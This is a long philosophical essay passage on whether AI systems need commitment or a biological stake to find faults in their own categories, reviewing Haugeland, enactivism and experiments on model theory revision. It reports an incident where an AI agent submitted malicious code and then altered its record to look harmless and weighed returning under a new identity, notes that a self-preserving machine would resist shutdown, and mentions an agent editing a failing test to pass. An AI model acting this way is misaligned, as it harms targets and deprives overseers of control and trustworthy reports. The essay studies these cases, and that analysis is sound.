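A robot could drop blocks onto buckets and record which ones stay inside with nothing at stake in the results. Some philosophers and biologists argue that such a system is not really testing its categories, because a failure gives it no reason to change them. They disagree about what it lacks. The philosopher John Haugeland thought it lacks commitment, which means being bound by a standard so that failing to meet it matters to the system itself. Johannes Jaeger thinks it lacks the need to stay alive, as do many enactive theorists, who hold that perceiving and thinking are things a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. If any of them is right, that would support Smith's premise that a system must care about getting things right.

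### What standards rule out

Haugeland set out his account in "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998), with chess as his main example. A rook needs no particular shape, so a bottle cap can be a rook if the players treat it as something that moves only along rows and columns. In Haugeland's terms, standards like this constitute the rook, meaning they determine what it is and what is possible for it.

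In *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, Temple (2017) explains that chess players need two kinds of skill to apply such standards. They use what Haugeland calls mundane skills to recognise and move the pieces, and constitutive skills to tell whether what happens on the board accords with the standards. Suppose a rook slides diagonally. Someone with only mundane skills might take it for an oddly shaped bishop, or for a rook that moves strangely. A player with constitutive skills recognises that a rook has done something a rook cannot do.

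Haugeland therefore distinguishes what is conceivable from what is possible. A diagonal rook move is conceivable, because players would recognise one if it happened, but the standards of chess exclude it. Science needs the same distinction, because a theory takes a risk only if it excludes some results that scientists could recognise. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland says that astrology is not credible because it takes no such risk.

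Standards also allow one observation to count against another. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical paper on Haugeland's essay, gives the example of someone who sees a deer in the distance, walks closer and sees a cow. The two observations conflict only for someone who holds that deer do not turn into cows, since otherwise the animal might have been a deer first and a cow later. Given that standard, the many close-up observations of a cow "gang up" on the single distant observation of a deer, as Haugeland puts it.

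This works only if the observer sticks to the standard. Someone who concluded that deer sometimes turn into cows would have no conflict left to resolve, and could explain away every later mistake in the same way. Haugeland writes that if people revise their skills at the first sign of trouble, "nothing is seriously excluded" and testing is a farce. But someone who would never give up a standard could never learn that it was a bad one. On Haugeland's account, a committed person refuses to accept an apparent impossibility and tries to find out what went wrong, but is willing to give up the whole framework if every attempt fails.

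### An impossible measurement

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory, about 730 kilometres away, were arriving some 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would. The neutrinos seemed to be faster than light by one part in 40,000. Relativity rules this out, but the instruments could register it, so the result was conceivable even though it was not possible.

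The physicists published the result and asked others to look for a mistake, rather than discarding it or declaring relativity false. By early 2012 they had traced the discrepancy mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic cable, and later measurements agreed with relativity. Haugeland calls this kind of effort ordinary responsibility, and thinks it drives most research. Astronomers made the same effort with Mercury's orbit, but no repair within Newton's theory worked. Such a case requires what Haugeland considers a deeper responsibility, which is to face the possibility that the whole framework must be abandoned.

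A program could combine this patience with this openness by following Bayes' rule. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to such an experiment having a hidden fault that makes neutrinos seem faster than light, and 1 in 100,000 to their really being faster. After one such result, a hidden fault is still about 1,000 times more likely than a failure of relativity. If an independent laboratory gets the same result, the probability that both experiments are faulty is 1 in 10,000, so faults are only 10 times more likely. If a third laboratory agrees, the probability that all three are faulty is 1 in a million, and a failure of relativity is now 10 times more likely.

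The calculation requires both explanations to be in the program's hypothesis space already, and it does not make anyone build the second and third experiments. Haugeland thinks scientists do such work because they "give a damn" whether theory and observation agree. But engineers can write a program that keeps choosing the experiment that would best separate its hypotheses until one is clearly the best supported. Haugeland needs to explain what such a program lacks if it does not count as committed.

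### Whether a standard can be false

Haugeland's account also has trouble with what happens when a framework fails. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* uses Hilary Putnam's example in which all cats turn out to be robots. If being an animal is one of the standards that constitute cats, Haugeland has to say there are no cats. It seems more natural to say that there are cats and that everyone was wrong about them. Haugeland writes that when objects bring down a framework they "annihilate themselves as what they are". The paper objects that on this view a standard can turn out to be unworkable but never mistaken.

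The objection matters because a scheme can be inadequate to something only if that thing still exists when the scheme fails. The moon, for example, still existed when the computer at Thule had no category for it. According to a review of *Giving a Damn*, a book of essays on Haugeland, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Steven Crowell reads him as saying that things remain after a total breakdown but become unintelligible. On this reading, there is still something that the old scheme failed to describe. But the reading does not explain how anyone could tell that the robots are the same things they used to call cats. Windridge tried to solve this problem by keeping a robot's basic actions fixed.

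### Why Haugeland thought computers lack commitment

In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland argues that people can choose whether to follow a rule, while a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He considers the reply that someone who disobeys an order out of conscience is also following a higher-priority rule, and calls it "absurd, and even vile".

That is a strong reaction but not much of an argument, and Haugeland's answer to another question in the same interview counts against it. The philosopher John Searle had imagined producing Chinese sentences by following instructions in English, and pointed out that he would not understand any Chinese. Haugeland replies that Searle would only be playing the processor, and that the hope was for the whole system to understand Chinese, not the processor. But the processor is also the part that cannot refuse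 an instruction. A language model can refuse a user's request while the processor running it executes every instruction, much as a person can refuse an order although none of their neurons can refuse to fire.

Haugeland could answer that a refusal developers have trained into a model is not a stand the model itself has taken. But parents and teachers also train children to refuse some things, so he would need to explain what turns a trained disposition into a person's own commitment. *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring* (2017) points out that Haugeland never gives a clear account of this kind of commitment, and disputes his claim that it is fundamentally an individual matter. *Haugeland’s understanding* (2025) nevertheless applies the idea to language models, arguing that nothing can understand language unless it cares and can take responsibility. If so, a language model understands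 nothing, which is a more basic problem than checking its scheme badly. But without a clear account of commitment, it is hard to know what would count as evidence that a model had it.

Functionalists, who define mental states by the part they play in producing behaviour, could say that a system cares whether its categories fit the world if it notices misfits, spends time and computing power on them, and passes up easy ways of hiding them, all without being asked. In this sense, a coding agent that edits a failing test to make it pass cares less than one that repairs the program. On this account, caring comes in degrees and researchers can measure it.

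Critics of functionalism reply that a system could do all of this even if nothing mattered to it. A chess program defends its king, but few people think it minds losing. This objection is serious if the question is whether a machine can suffer or deserves moral concern, but weaker if the question is whether a machine can discover that its scheme is inadequate, because that discovery depends on what the machine does when its scheme doesn't fit the world. A chess program is a poor example of this because it never tests the rules of chess, whether or not it minds losing.

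### From staying alive to having standards

In the biological version of the claim, an organism's stake is its self-maintenance, the continuous production of the parts and conditions it needs to exist. Jaeger gives the example of a cell, which makes its own proteins and membranes, while the membranes let in nutrients and maintain the conditions new proteins need to fold. He says the cell's main goal is to keep doing this, and that nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else.

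Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, trace a path from self-maintenance to standards of success, drawing on the enactive theorist Ezequiel Di Paolo among others. (Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions.) Extended to representational schemes, the argument has six steps:

1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity keeps rebuilding it.
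2. Some events therefore help it and others threaten it, whatever any observer thinks. This gives it a standard of success and failure of its own.
3. An organism that can sense how well it is doing can act on this standard before it is too late.
4. Its needs determine what is relevant to it, and therefore which things it treats as alike.
5. If its way of grouping things fails, the organism itself suffers, so it has a reason to find a better one.
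6. A program does not rebuild itself, and people supply its goals, so it has no such reason.

Di Paolo argued for the third step in 2005. He pointed out that self-maintenance alone separates only the living from the dead, so for things to get better or worse for an organism, it must also monitor and regulate its own condition.

The second step is plausible, but persistence alone cannot support it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, note that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can maintain a stable state, as a cell can. A thermostat's target comes from whoever set it. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but nobody thinks the flame has made a mistake when it goes out. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore require a system to regenerate the structures that keep it going, and to depend on doing so.

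The fifth step is the weakest, because an organism can have its life at stake and still be unable to question its categories. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. If street lamps shine behind the beach, many crawl inland and die. Each hatchling's life depends on telling the lamps from the sky over the sea, but that doesn't enable it to notice that the brightest light no longer marks the sea. Natural selection may eventually change how turtles find the sea, but no individual turtle revises the scheme.

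López-Díaz and Gershenson build this gap into their theory. They separate autonomy (a system's regeneration of its own structures) from goal-directedness, agency and what they call open-endedness. Only an open-ended system can rebuild the variables it measures, the means by which it acts and the norms it follows. Rebuilding these comes close to revising a scheme, and their theory allows a system to maintain itself without being able to do so. They also complain that enactive theorists do not always specify what internal organisation an organism needs to anticipate and adapt.

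Self-maintenance may not be enough to check a scheme, even with social standards added. Temple discusses chimpanzees in the Congo basin that fish for termites with two tools, a stout stick and a thinner one whose end they have made into a brush. Young chimpanzees learn from older ones what each tool is for, so in Temple's view the group has a limited form of standards. But he finds no sign that chimpanzees notice when two of their skills give conflicting results, or change their skills to make their picture of the world consistent. This is not conclusive, because it is difficult to find out what a chimpanzee has noticed.

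If having a stake is necessary for checking a scheme, even if it is not sufficient, a language model without a stake cannot check its own. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that language models fail two conditions for autonomous agency and partly fail a third. A model is neither produced nor directly affected by its own activity, it does not generate its own norms or goals, and it is not fully the source of its interactions, since a user normally starts them. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". An agent that writes notes and reads them later is affected by what it did before, although its weights stay the same. But it still does not have to act to exist, so on the enactive argument it would have no stake.

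### Whether survival favours true categories

The need to stay alive gives an organism a reason to prefer useful categories, which may not be the most accurate ones. Suppose an animal hears rustling in the grass, and that a predator causes 1 rustle in 50 while the wind causes the rest. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and failing to run from a predator does as much harm as losing 1,000 units. An animal that treats every rustle as danger loses 1 unit per rustle, whereas one that never runs loses the equivalent of 20 on average. An animal that could perfectly distinguish predators from wind would lose only 0.02 on average, saving 0.98 units per rustle compared with always running. But if the bigger brain or keener ears this requires would use more than 0.98 units per rustle, the animal is better off treating every rustle as danger, even though it would be wrong 98 percent of the time.

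Accuracy can help in the longer run, because a category that suits one purpose may fail when circumstances change. If the grass dies back and rustles become rare, an animal that understands what causes the rustles will adapt sooner. An organism with many goals in a changing world therefore has some reason to want accurate categories. The same reason applies to a machine with many tasks, whether or not it has to keep itself alive.

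Enactive theorists may not want to distinguish true categories from useful ones. Rafiee and Sutton write that on their view perception is made adequate by skilful engagement with the environment, rather than by the accuracy of an internal picture. If so, the enactive argument cannot support everything Smith asked for. He wanted a system to defer to the world even when a false representation would serve it better, and the animal that runs from every rustle has no reason to defer in this way.

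Scientists often study things that make no difference to their survival. A radio astronomer who misclassifies distant galaxies is in no danger from the mistake. An enactive theorist can reply that people also have careers, friendships and ways of life to maintain. But Smith himself described judgment as dispassionate, and a career can be a reason to protect a bad scheme, since the people who made their names with it have the most to lose if it fails.

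Haugeland's account can explain the astronomer better than the biological account can. An astronomer who wants to get the galaxies right has something at stake, even without wanting any particular answer. A harder case for Haugeland is a bored laboratory technician who records an odd reading because the job requires it and does not care what it means. Haugeland says that someone indifferent to conflicts between theory and observation "couldn't possibly be a scientist". That may be right, but the technician has still recorded that something does not fit, and colleagues who do care can work out why. The laboratory as a whole may therefore have the commitment even if some of its members do not.

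### Commitment as a social status

The philosopher Robert Brandom treats commitment as a social status. Someone who makes a claim takes on an obligation to give reasons for it and accept what follows from it, and others can hold them to this regardless of how that person feels. Temple contrasts this with Haugeland's idea of commitment, which is closer to devotion to a way of life and gets its authority from the committed person.

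On Brandom's view, the bored technician commits to the reading by reporting it. A machine could also have commitments, provided it could give and respond to reasons and others treated it as answerable. So far, people tend to hold someone else responsible for what a machine says. In 2024, for example, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

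Haugeland objected that social standards cannot explain how a whole community could be wrong. A gesture is a proper greeting if everyone takes it to be one, but the moon is still the moon even if everyone at an air defence headquarters takes it for a missile. He concluded that thought must be judged by both what the community accepts and how the objects are. Brandom had already tried to allow for such mistakes in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He argued that people who keep track of each other's commitments distinguish what is correct from what anyone takes to be correct, and that each of them can apply this distinction to the whole community. This explains how people can have the idea that everyone might be wrong. But to discover a particular shared mistake, someone must notice evidence that the shared scheme does not predict, and Brandom's account of status does not require anyone to look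 for such evidence.

A social account nevertheless has a practical advantage for AI, because people can require a system to justify its categories without first determining whether it cares. A hospital could require a diagnostic program to record every case that fits none of its categories and to explain its choice when a doctor challenges it. The hospital's staff would supply whatever concern the program lacked.

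### Whether a training penalty is a stake

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce a penalty for the difference between the network's output and a target. The penalty changes the network, but it is less clear that the network has anything to lose. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so later mistakes do not change the network. In this respect, training is more like natural selection than hunger. The deaths of slow gazelles helped make gazelles fast, but a living gazelle also has something to lose now.

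Rafiee and Sutton ask separately whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. They answer no to both for a classifier trained on labelled pictures, since the classifier cannot tell whether its answer is right unless someone supplies the label. They say the same of language models. This is fair for a model that only produces text, but an agent can run a program it has written and learn from the error message that the program does not work. The agent is still checking its own work even though the message comes from outside it, just as a scientist checks a hypothesis against an instrument's reading.

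Reinforcement learning comes closer to what enactivists want. Many such systems learn to predict their future rewards, so they can evaluate a move as bad before any penalty arrives. But designers normally choose what to reward, and the system continues to exist however little reward it gets. Rafiee and Sutton therefore see a resemblance to enactive ideas but not an equivalence.

How a penalty is measured matters more for finding an inadequate scheme than who chose the penalty. Suppose a traffic-light controller is penalized for every minute that a metal detector under the road registers a waiting vehicle. If the detector misses a bicycle, the cyclist's wait adds nothing to the penalty. Because the penalty uses the same categories as the scheme, it cannot reveal what the scheme leaves out. A poisonous mushroom, by contrast, harms an animal whether or not the animal has a category for poison.

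The best reason to think that something like a biological stake would help is that a harm can occur without anyone having described it in advance. But the harm does not have to fall on the system itself. If the city adds a penalty for every complaint it receives, an angry cyclist can raise the controller's total penalty even though the controller has no category for bicycles. The controller would still not be alive, but the higher total would be evidence that its categories were missing something.

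### Machines that can be harmed

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that have something at stake, as living things do. Living things keep conditions such as their temperature and energy supply within the limits they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio suggested making robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots could detect damage to themselves and act to stay within safe limits. They thought such machines might acquire an equivalent of feelings and come to care about what they do, and that this would help the machines cope with a wider range of environments.

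A soft robot of this kind could discover some faults in its scheme that its designers had not foreseen. If it put all small objects into one category and kept cutting itself on some of them, the damage would give it a reason to divide the category. But it would learn only about mistakes that hurt it, and classifying the moon as a missile would cause it no physical damage. Jaeger could also object that the designers had chosen the safe limits, so the goal of staying within them still came from outside the robot. He thinks that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

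The proposal also has a drawback, because a machine that checks its categories to preserve itself has a reason to resist being switched off, even by people who have noticed that its categories are wrong.

### Real people and simulated ones

If harm to others matters to a system, then telling it that a victim is real should change what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case with real targets in its *Incident Report* (2026). On 28 July, its security team detected unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Scientific American reports that one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos, submitted malicious code to a software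 project. When the project's maintainer challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The incident alone does not show whether the maintainer being real made any difference to the agent. The agent may have assumed the maintainer was part of a test, since developers often test models in invented settings. To investigate this, researchers could run the same scenario many times, telling the model that its target is a real person in half the runs and simulated in the other half. They could separately ask the model whether attacking a real person would be harmful.

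Suppose the model attacked equally often whether the target was real or simulated, but said when asked that attacking a real person would be harmful. It could describe the difference, but the difference would not guide its actions. On a functional view of caring, the difference would matter little to the model while it was attacking, and its statement that harm mattered would be weak evidence that it cared about harm. Similarly, a model might say that its categories could be wrong and then do nothing to check them.

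Even that result would not show that nothing mattered to the model. It might not have believed what the researchers told it, or it might have given the person's interests some weight, but less than completing the task. People also do things that they would call harmful if asked. The opposite result would be hard to interpret too, because a model that attacked less often after hearing that its target was real might have held back only because it suspected it was being tested.

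An experiment like this would also give only indirect evidence about assessing a scheme. The model would already have the categories "real person" and "harmful", so the experiment would test whether it acted on a distinction it could draw, not whether it would look for one its scheme lacked.

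## What AI systems do when their categories do not fit

Researchers have seldom tested whether an AI system can carry out the whole process of finding fault with its own representational scheme. Most experiments cover one part, such as noticing a misfit, diagnosing its cause or finding new rules. Test designers also do some of the work. They may choose the observations that matter, list the possible explanations, or decide beforehand which new theory counts as correct, so a high score shows what the system can do with that help.

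### Noticing that something does not fit

A language model can show that it has noticed a question has no answer by declining to give one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including questions that rested on a false premise, left out necessary information, or asked about things nobody knows. The models often answered anyway, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training "reasoning" models to work through problems in many steps reduced their ability to decline by 24 percent on average. The loss occurred even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on.

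One likely reason is that the problems in this training nearly always have an answer. A model that has practised only on complete problems may learn to fill in a missing number instead of asking for it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction made models decline to answer more often, so the models had some ability to decline they were not using.

A model can decline an unanswerable question without assessing whether its categories fit. If it has to calculate how long a train journey takes but is not given the distance, it already has the category "distance" and only has to detect that the value is missing. People had also decided beforehand which questions were unanswerable.

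Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested whether models could find mistakes in theories they had written themselves. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar physics, worked out rules, rewrote them precisely and used them to make predictions. In a fresh session, each model then reviewed its original rules, the precise version and the predictions. In 30 trials, at least one of the three contained an error, and in 22 of those trials the model's review reported none.

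The models had no new observations when they reviewed their work, so they could only reread it. A model that had misread the evidence the first time could easily misread it again. This makes the result less surprising, and it shows why asking a system whether its theory is sound is a poor substitute for giving it a way to test the theory.

Even a system that checks its predictions against the world may not detect that its representational scheme is poor. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The network learned to predict each planet's next position very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its outputs. If the network had learned to represent gravity,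 the formula should have been Newton's. Instead, they found a different incorrect formula for each group of solar systems.

A simple case shows how a network can predict orbits without representing gravity. Suppose a planet moves steadily around its star in a circle, covering an angle *a* between one observation and the next. If positions are measured from the star, then

next position = 2 cos(*a*) × current position − previous position

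When *a* is 60 degrees, 2 cos(*a*) is 1, so the next position is the current one minus the previous one. A program can estimate 2 cos(*a*) from three earlier positions and then predict the orbit perfectly, without a category for mass or force. But it can't work out what would happen if the star lost half its mass, because nothing in the formula stands for the star's mass.

As long as such a program is given only ordinary orbits, its predictions succeed and there is no misfit to detect. A posterior predictive check on those orbits would find nothing either. Vafa and colleagues exposed the fault by setting the network a different task, which they knew to choose because they already knew Newton's law. Nobody could use the same method to check a network in a field where the right theory is unknown. The method might also miss information about gravity that a network contains but a little extra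 training fails to bring out. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, thinks that AI models cannot yet infer general laws from sparse data, according to 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

### Diagnosing the scheme as the cause

*Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (Olivieri and Hernández, 2026) proposes a way to judge whether a failing theory should be adjusted or replaced, since the size of its error is not enough to decide. The method fits the same theory separately to data from two ranges of conditions, then compares what the two versions predict for the conditions in between. If no adjustment makes the versions agree, the theory probably needs a new concept. The idea comes from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local descriptions can be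 joined into a global one.

Their main example is the addition of speeds. If a spaceship moves at speed *u* and fires a probe forwards at speed *v*, Galileo's rule gives the probe a total speed of *u* + *v*. In relativity, with speeds written as fractions of the speed of light, the total is (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*).

Suppose a program can adjust Galileo's rule only by multiplying the sum by a number *k*. When both speeds are 0.1 of the speed of light, the correct total is 0.198, so the program sets *k* to 0.99. When both are 0.8, the correct total is 0.976, so it sets *k* to 0.61. Each version fits its own data, but when both speeds are 0.5, the first predicts 0.99 and the second 0.61, while the correct total is 0.8. The two versions are supposed to be the same law, so their disagreement suggests that the law is missing more than the right value of *k*. It has no speed that is the same for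 every observer.

A pendulum is a contrasting case. The simplest formula treats the time of a swing as independent of its width, which is nearly true for small swings. For wider ones, a physicist can add a correction that depends on the angle. Fitting this correction to narrow swings gives roughly the same result as fitting it to wide ones, so the old concepts are enough.

Olivieri and Hernández turn this into a score that adds up a candidate theory's penalties for fitting the data badly, being inconsistent in the overlap, breaking physical constraints, and failing to reproduce the old theory where it worked. Another penalty, for introducing new concepts, stops the program from inventing one whenever that would improve the fit slightly. In one of the problems about speeds, Galileo's rule scored 3.870, a more flexible formula without a new concept scored 0.771, and the relativistic rule had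 the lowest score, 0.401.

The test had 30 problems of six kinds. Three kinds needed a new concept, as the move from classical to quantum theories of radiation did, and three needed only a correction. For each problem, the program chose one of three to five candidates. It picked the intended one 27 times, and in all 30 problems it was right about whether a new concept was needed.

The comparison between local fits contributed only a little to this result. A simpler score based only on how well each candidate fitted the new data also picked the intended one 27 times, though it was wrong three times about whether a new concept was needed. When the researchers removed only the penalty for disagreement in the overlap, the program picked the intended candidate 29 times and was wrong once about whether a new concept was needed. With 30 problems, a difference of one or two is weak evidence either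 way.

The researchers also did most of the diagnosis themselves. They wrote all the candidates, divided the data into ranges and set the penalty for each new concept. For the problems about speeds, they penalised any rule that allowed a combined speed faster than light, which gave the program much of Einstein's insight before it started. They say they left inventing candidates for later work.

The criterion has some support from the history of astronomy. In 1894 Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury's orbit by adjusting Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He showed that raising the power from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for the unexplained 43 seconds of arc per century in the turning of Mercury's orbit. But the same change would turn the moon's orbit by about 140 extra seconds per century, which Ernest Brown's calculations of the moon's motion soon excluded.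 This ruled out an easy repair within the old theory, though astronomers still didn't know what the new one should be.

Local fits can also disagree because of measurement error. If one laboratory measures low speeds and another measures high ones, a badly calibrated instrument in either could make a correct theory seem wrong. Someone still has to check for such faults, as physicists did when neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light.

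A language model can recount how scientists made this kind of diagnosis in the past, which can make it seem able to diagnose on its own. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a way to separate diagnosis from recall. An open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters received two rival explanations of the same findings and had to pick the one that reinterpreted them. One case was the 1998 finding that distant exploding stars were dimmer than expected, which could be explained by grey dust in the way or by an unknown "dark energy" speeding up the expansion of the universe. The other cases were relativity, a new kind of crystal, and two that the researchers made up.

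The model chose correctly in 52 of 60 trials when the descriptions used the real names. When the researchers substituted neutral names but kept the statistics, it was right in 29, which is what guessing would produce. The change made no difference for relativity, where the model was right in all 12 trials in both versions because it could recognise the famous formula whatever the letters stood for. Excluding relativity, it was right in 17 of 48 trials with neutral names.

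The model had apparently memorized which explanation scientists eventually accepted. It is small by current standards, and a stronger model might do better on the anonymous versions. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust any test that uses problems from famous episodes in science without disguising them.

### Programs that add a concept

The computer scientist Alan Bundy and colleagues at Edinburgh wrote programs that could repair an ontology in physics. *Towards Ontology Evolution in Physics* (2008), by Bundy and Michael Chan, describes the approach. Their system, GALILEO, used general plans for handling conflicts between theory and observation. One plan, called "Where's my stuff?", applies when a theory requires more of something than anyone can observe. It splits the quantity into a visible part and an invisible part.

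Stars at the edges of galaxies, for example, orbit faster than the gravity of visible matter allows. Suppose their orbits require ten units of mass and telescopes show two. The program defines a new quantity, invisible mass, and assigns it the remaining eight units. Astronomers call this dark matter. The same plan can reconstruct Joseph Black's eighteenth-century discovery of latent heat. Melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, so the plan divides heat into a part that a thermometer shows and a part that it does not.

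Such a repair gives the program a term it lacked before. Its designers supplied a way to form the concept, but they did not have to list "dark matter" in advance. This counts against the view that a program can use only the categories its designers foresaw.

Bundy's programs could construct competing repairs but could not determine which was right. A second plan lets a supposed constant vary, and for the same galaxies it gives a theory in which gravity behaves differently at very small accelerations. Some physicists defend a theory of this kind. The "Where's my stuff?" plan would also have proposed the planet Vulcan, which does not exist, to explain Mercury's orbit. The researchers had taken their plans from the history of physics and written each conflict in logic before the program began, so they had already noticed the problem and partly diagnosed it.

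Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, apply a similar approach to Einstein's discovery that time is relative. They describe his reasoning as a sequence of formal rules, and a program then reconstructs it. One rule swaps an assumption with a conclusion. Earlier physicists had assumed that time is the same for everyone and concluded that the measured speed of light should depend on the observer's motion. Einstein assumed instead that the speed of light is constant and concluded that time is not the same for everyone. The rule makes this step precise, but almost any assumption in physics could be swapped in the same way. Einstein had to work out which one to swap, whereas Aguilar and Aguirre already knew from history.

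A language model can suggest new ways of viewing a problem without formal rules. In *The Little Scientist*, Travis Smith (2026) built an agent that formed a hypothesis, predicted a score, wrote a program, tested it and compared the result with the prediction. When the agent stopped making progress, a second agent, named after Thomas Kuhn, received an assumption to question and an inspiration from another field, such as how architects design buildings to bear loads and fail gracefully.

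The agent's task was to find short patterns in DNA where certain proteins attach. It wrote a program that scored 0.842 across 132 proteins, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool. The program also ran 11 times faster. The agent's notes read like an account of scientific research, so a reader could easily have credited its method for the result.

Travis Smith then tested ten versions of the procedure against a much simpler one, which asked the same language model for separate attempts and favoured whatever scored well. Seven of the ten did not beat it. The full procedure did worse than the simpler one and used seven to eight times as much text. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. A language model can therefore write a convincing account of a change in perspective that does not improve the result.

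He concludes that language-model agents do not reason their way beyond what they learned in training. This goes further than the experiment supports, because the agent had a fixed scoring system and a task that researchers had worked on for decades, so it may not have needed new concepts. Questioning assumptions could matter more on a problem where the usual assumptions were wrong.

### Finding the rules of an invented world

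Zhang designed such problems by giving models worlds in which ordinary physics fails. In the first, an object's speed depends on how hard something is pushing it at that moment, so a block moves at full speed as soon as the push begins and stops as soon as it ends. In the second, motion follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster than light ones and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent per second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup and the size of an orbit.

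The models received 10 or 12 observations in everyday language and had to find a small set of rules that explained them all. They could not use words such as "inertia", "friction" or "energy". To pass, a model needed correct rules, a precise restatement of them and correct predictions for new situations. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised. Each model tried each world five times.

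| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed depends on the present push | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Everything shrinks by 1 percent per second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. If organisation had not counted, the models would have passed 9 of the 15 trials in that world instead of 6. Gemini's failures are more relevant to scheme revision, because in four of its five trials in that world it interpreted the observations using ordinary physics, which they contradicted.

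The models made 60 numerical predictions about the third world. Every one had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because a model stated the new rule and then calculated with an old one. Suppose a spring's swing starts at 10 centimetres and shrinks by 1 percent each second. After 100 seconds it should be 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 centimetres. A model would predict about 6 centimetres if it applied the 1 percent loss to the spring's energy, which in ordinary physics depends on the square of the swing.

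Several features of the test made it harder than revising a scheme needs to be. The models could not do experiments, although one more measurement might have revealed a mistake. The graders also counted any mention of a forbidden idea as a failure, even when the model named it in order to set it aside, which a scientist comparing two theories needs to be able to do. Claude lost marks for writing that it would not "silently import a standard-physics answer" about a falling feather.

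In other respects, the test made the models' task easier. The list of forbidden words included "inertia" and "friction", a strong hint that ordinary physics would not help, so the models hardly had to notice that it failed. Zhang had also chosen observations that pointed to the rule and left out the thousands of irrelevant ones that a real investigator would have to sort through. The models' successes show that they can sometimes build a simple new theory after someone has told them, in effect, that they need one.

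### The pre-1911 test

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious test in February 2026. He would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

By 1911, much of the assessment was already in print. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he had argued that someone falling freely would not feel gravity, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Combining all this into a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time would still be an extraordinary achievement,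 but it would mainly show that the system could revise a scheme after someone else had found the weak point. A cutoff in 1904, before special relativity, would leave more of the assessment to the system.

Researchers need to run the test on a model trained only on old text, and several groups have trained such models. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to forget the last century does not reliably remove its knowledge of that period.

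张 describes Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla that used only text from before 1900. Hla gave the project's model findings that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who cannot tell gravity from acceleration. When asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum. It did not develop the suggestion, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the style of old physics books.

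Hla's choice of questions helped the model a great deal, because in 1900 nobody could be sure which of the many puzzles in physics would overturn the field. The good answer also stands out only to someone who knows what came next. A physicist of the time who read a hundred such answers would have had little reason to pursue that one.

The failures are weak evidence about larger systems. A closely related model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens, or pieces of text. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of text written up to 1930. The strongest current models learn from far more text. There may not be enough surviving writing from before 1911 to train a comparable model, in which case a failure could reflect a shortage of training text.

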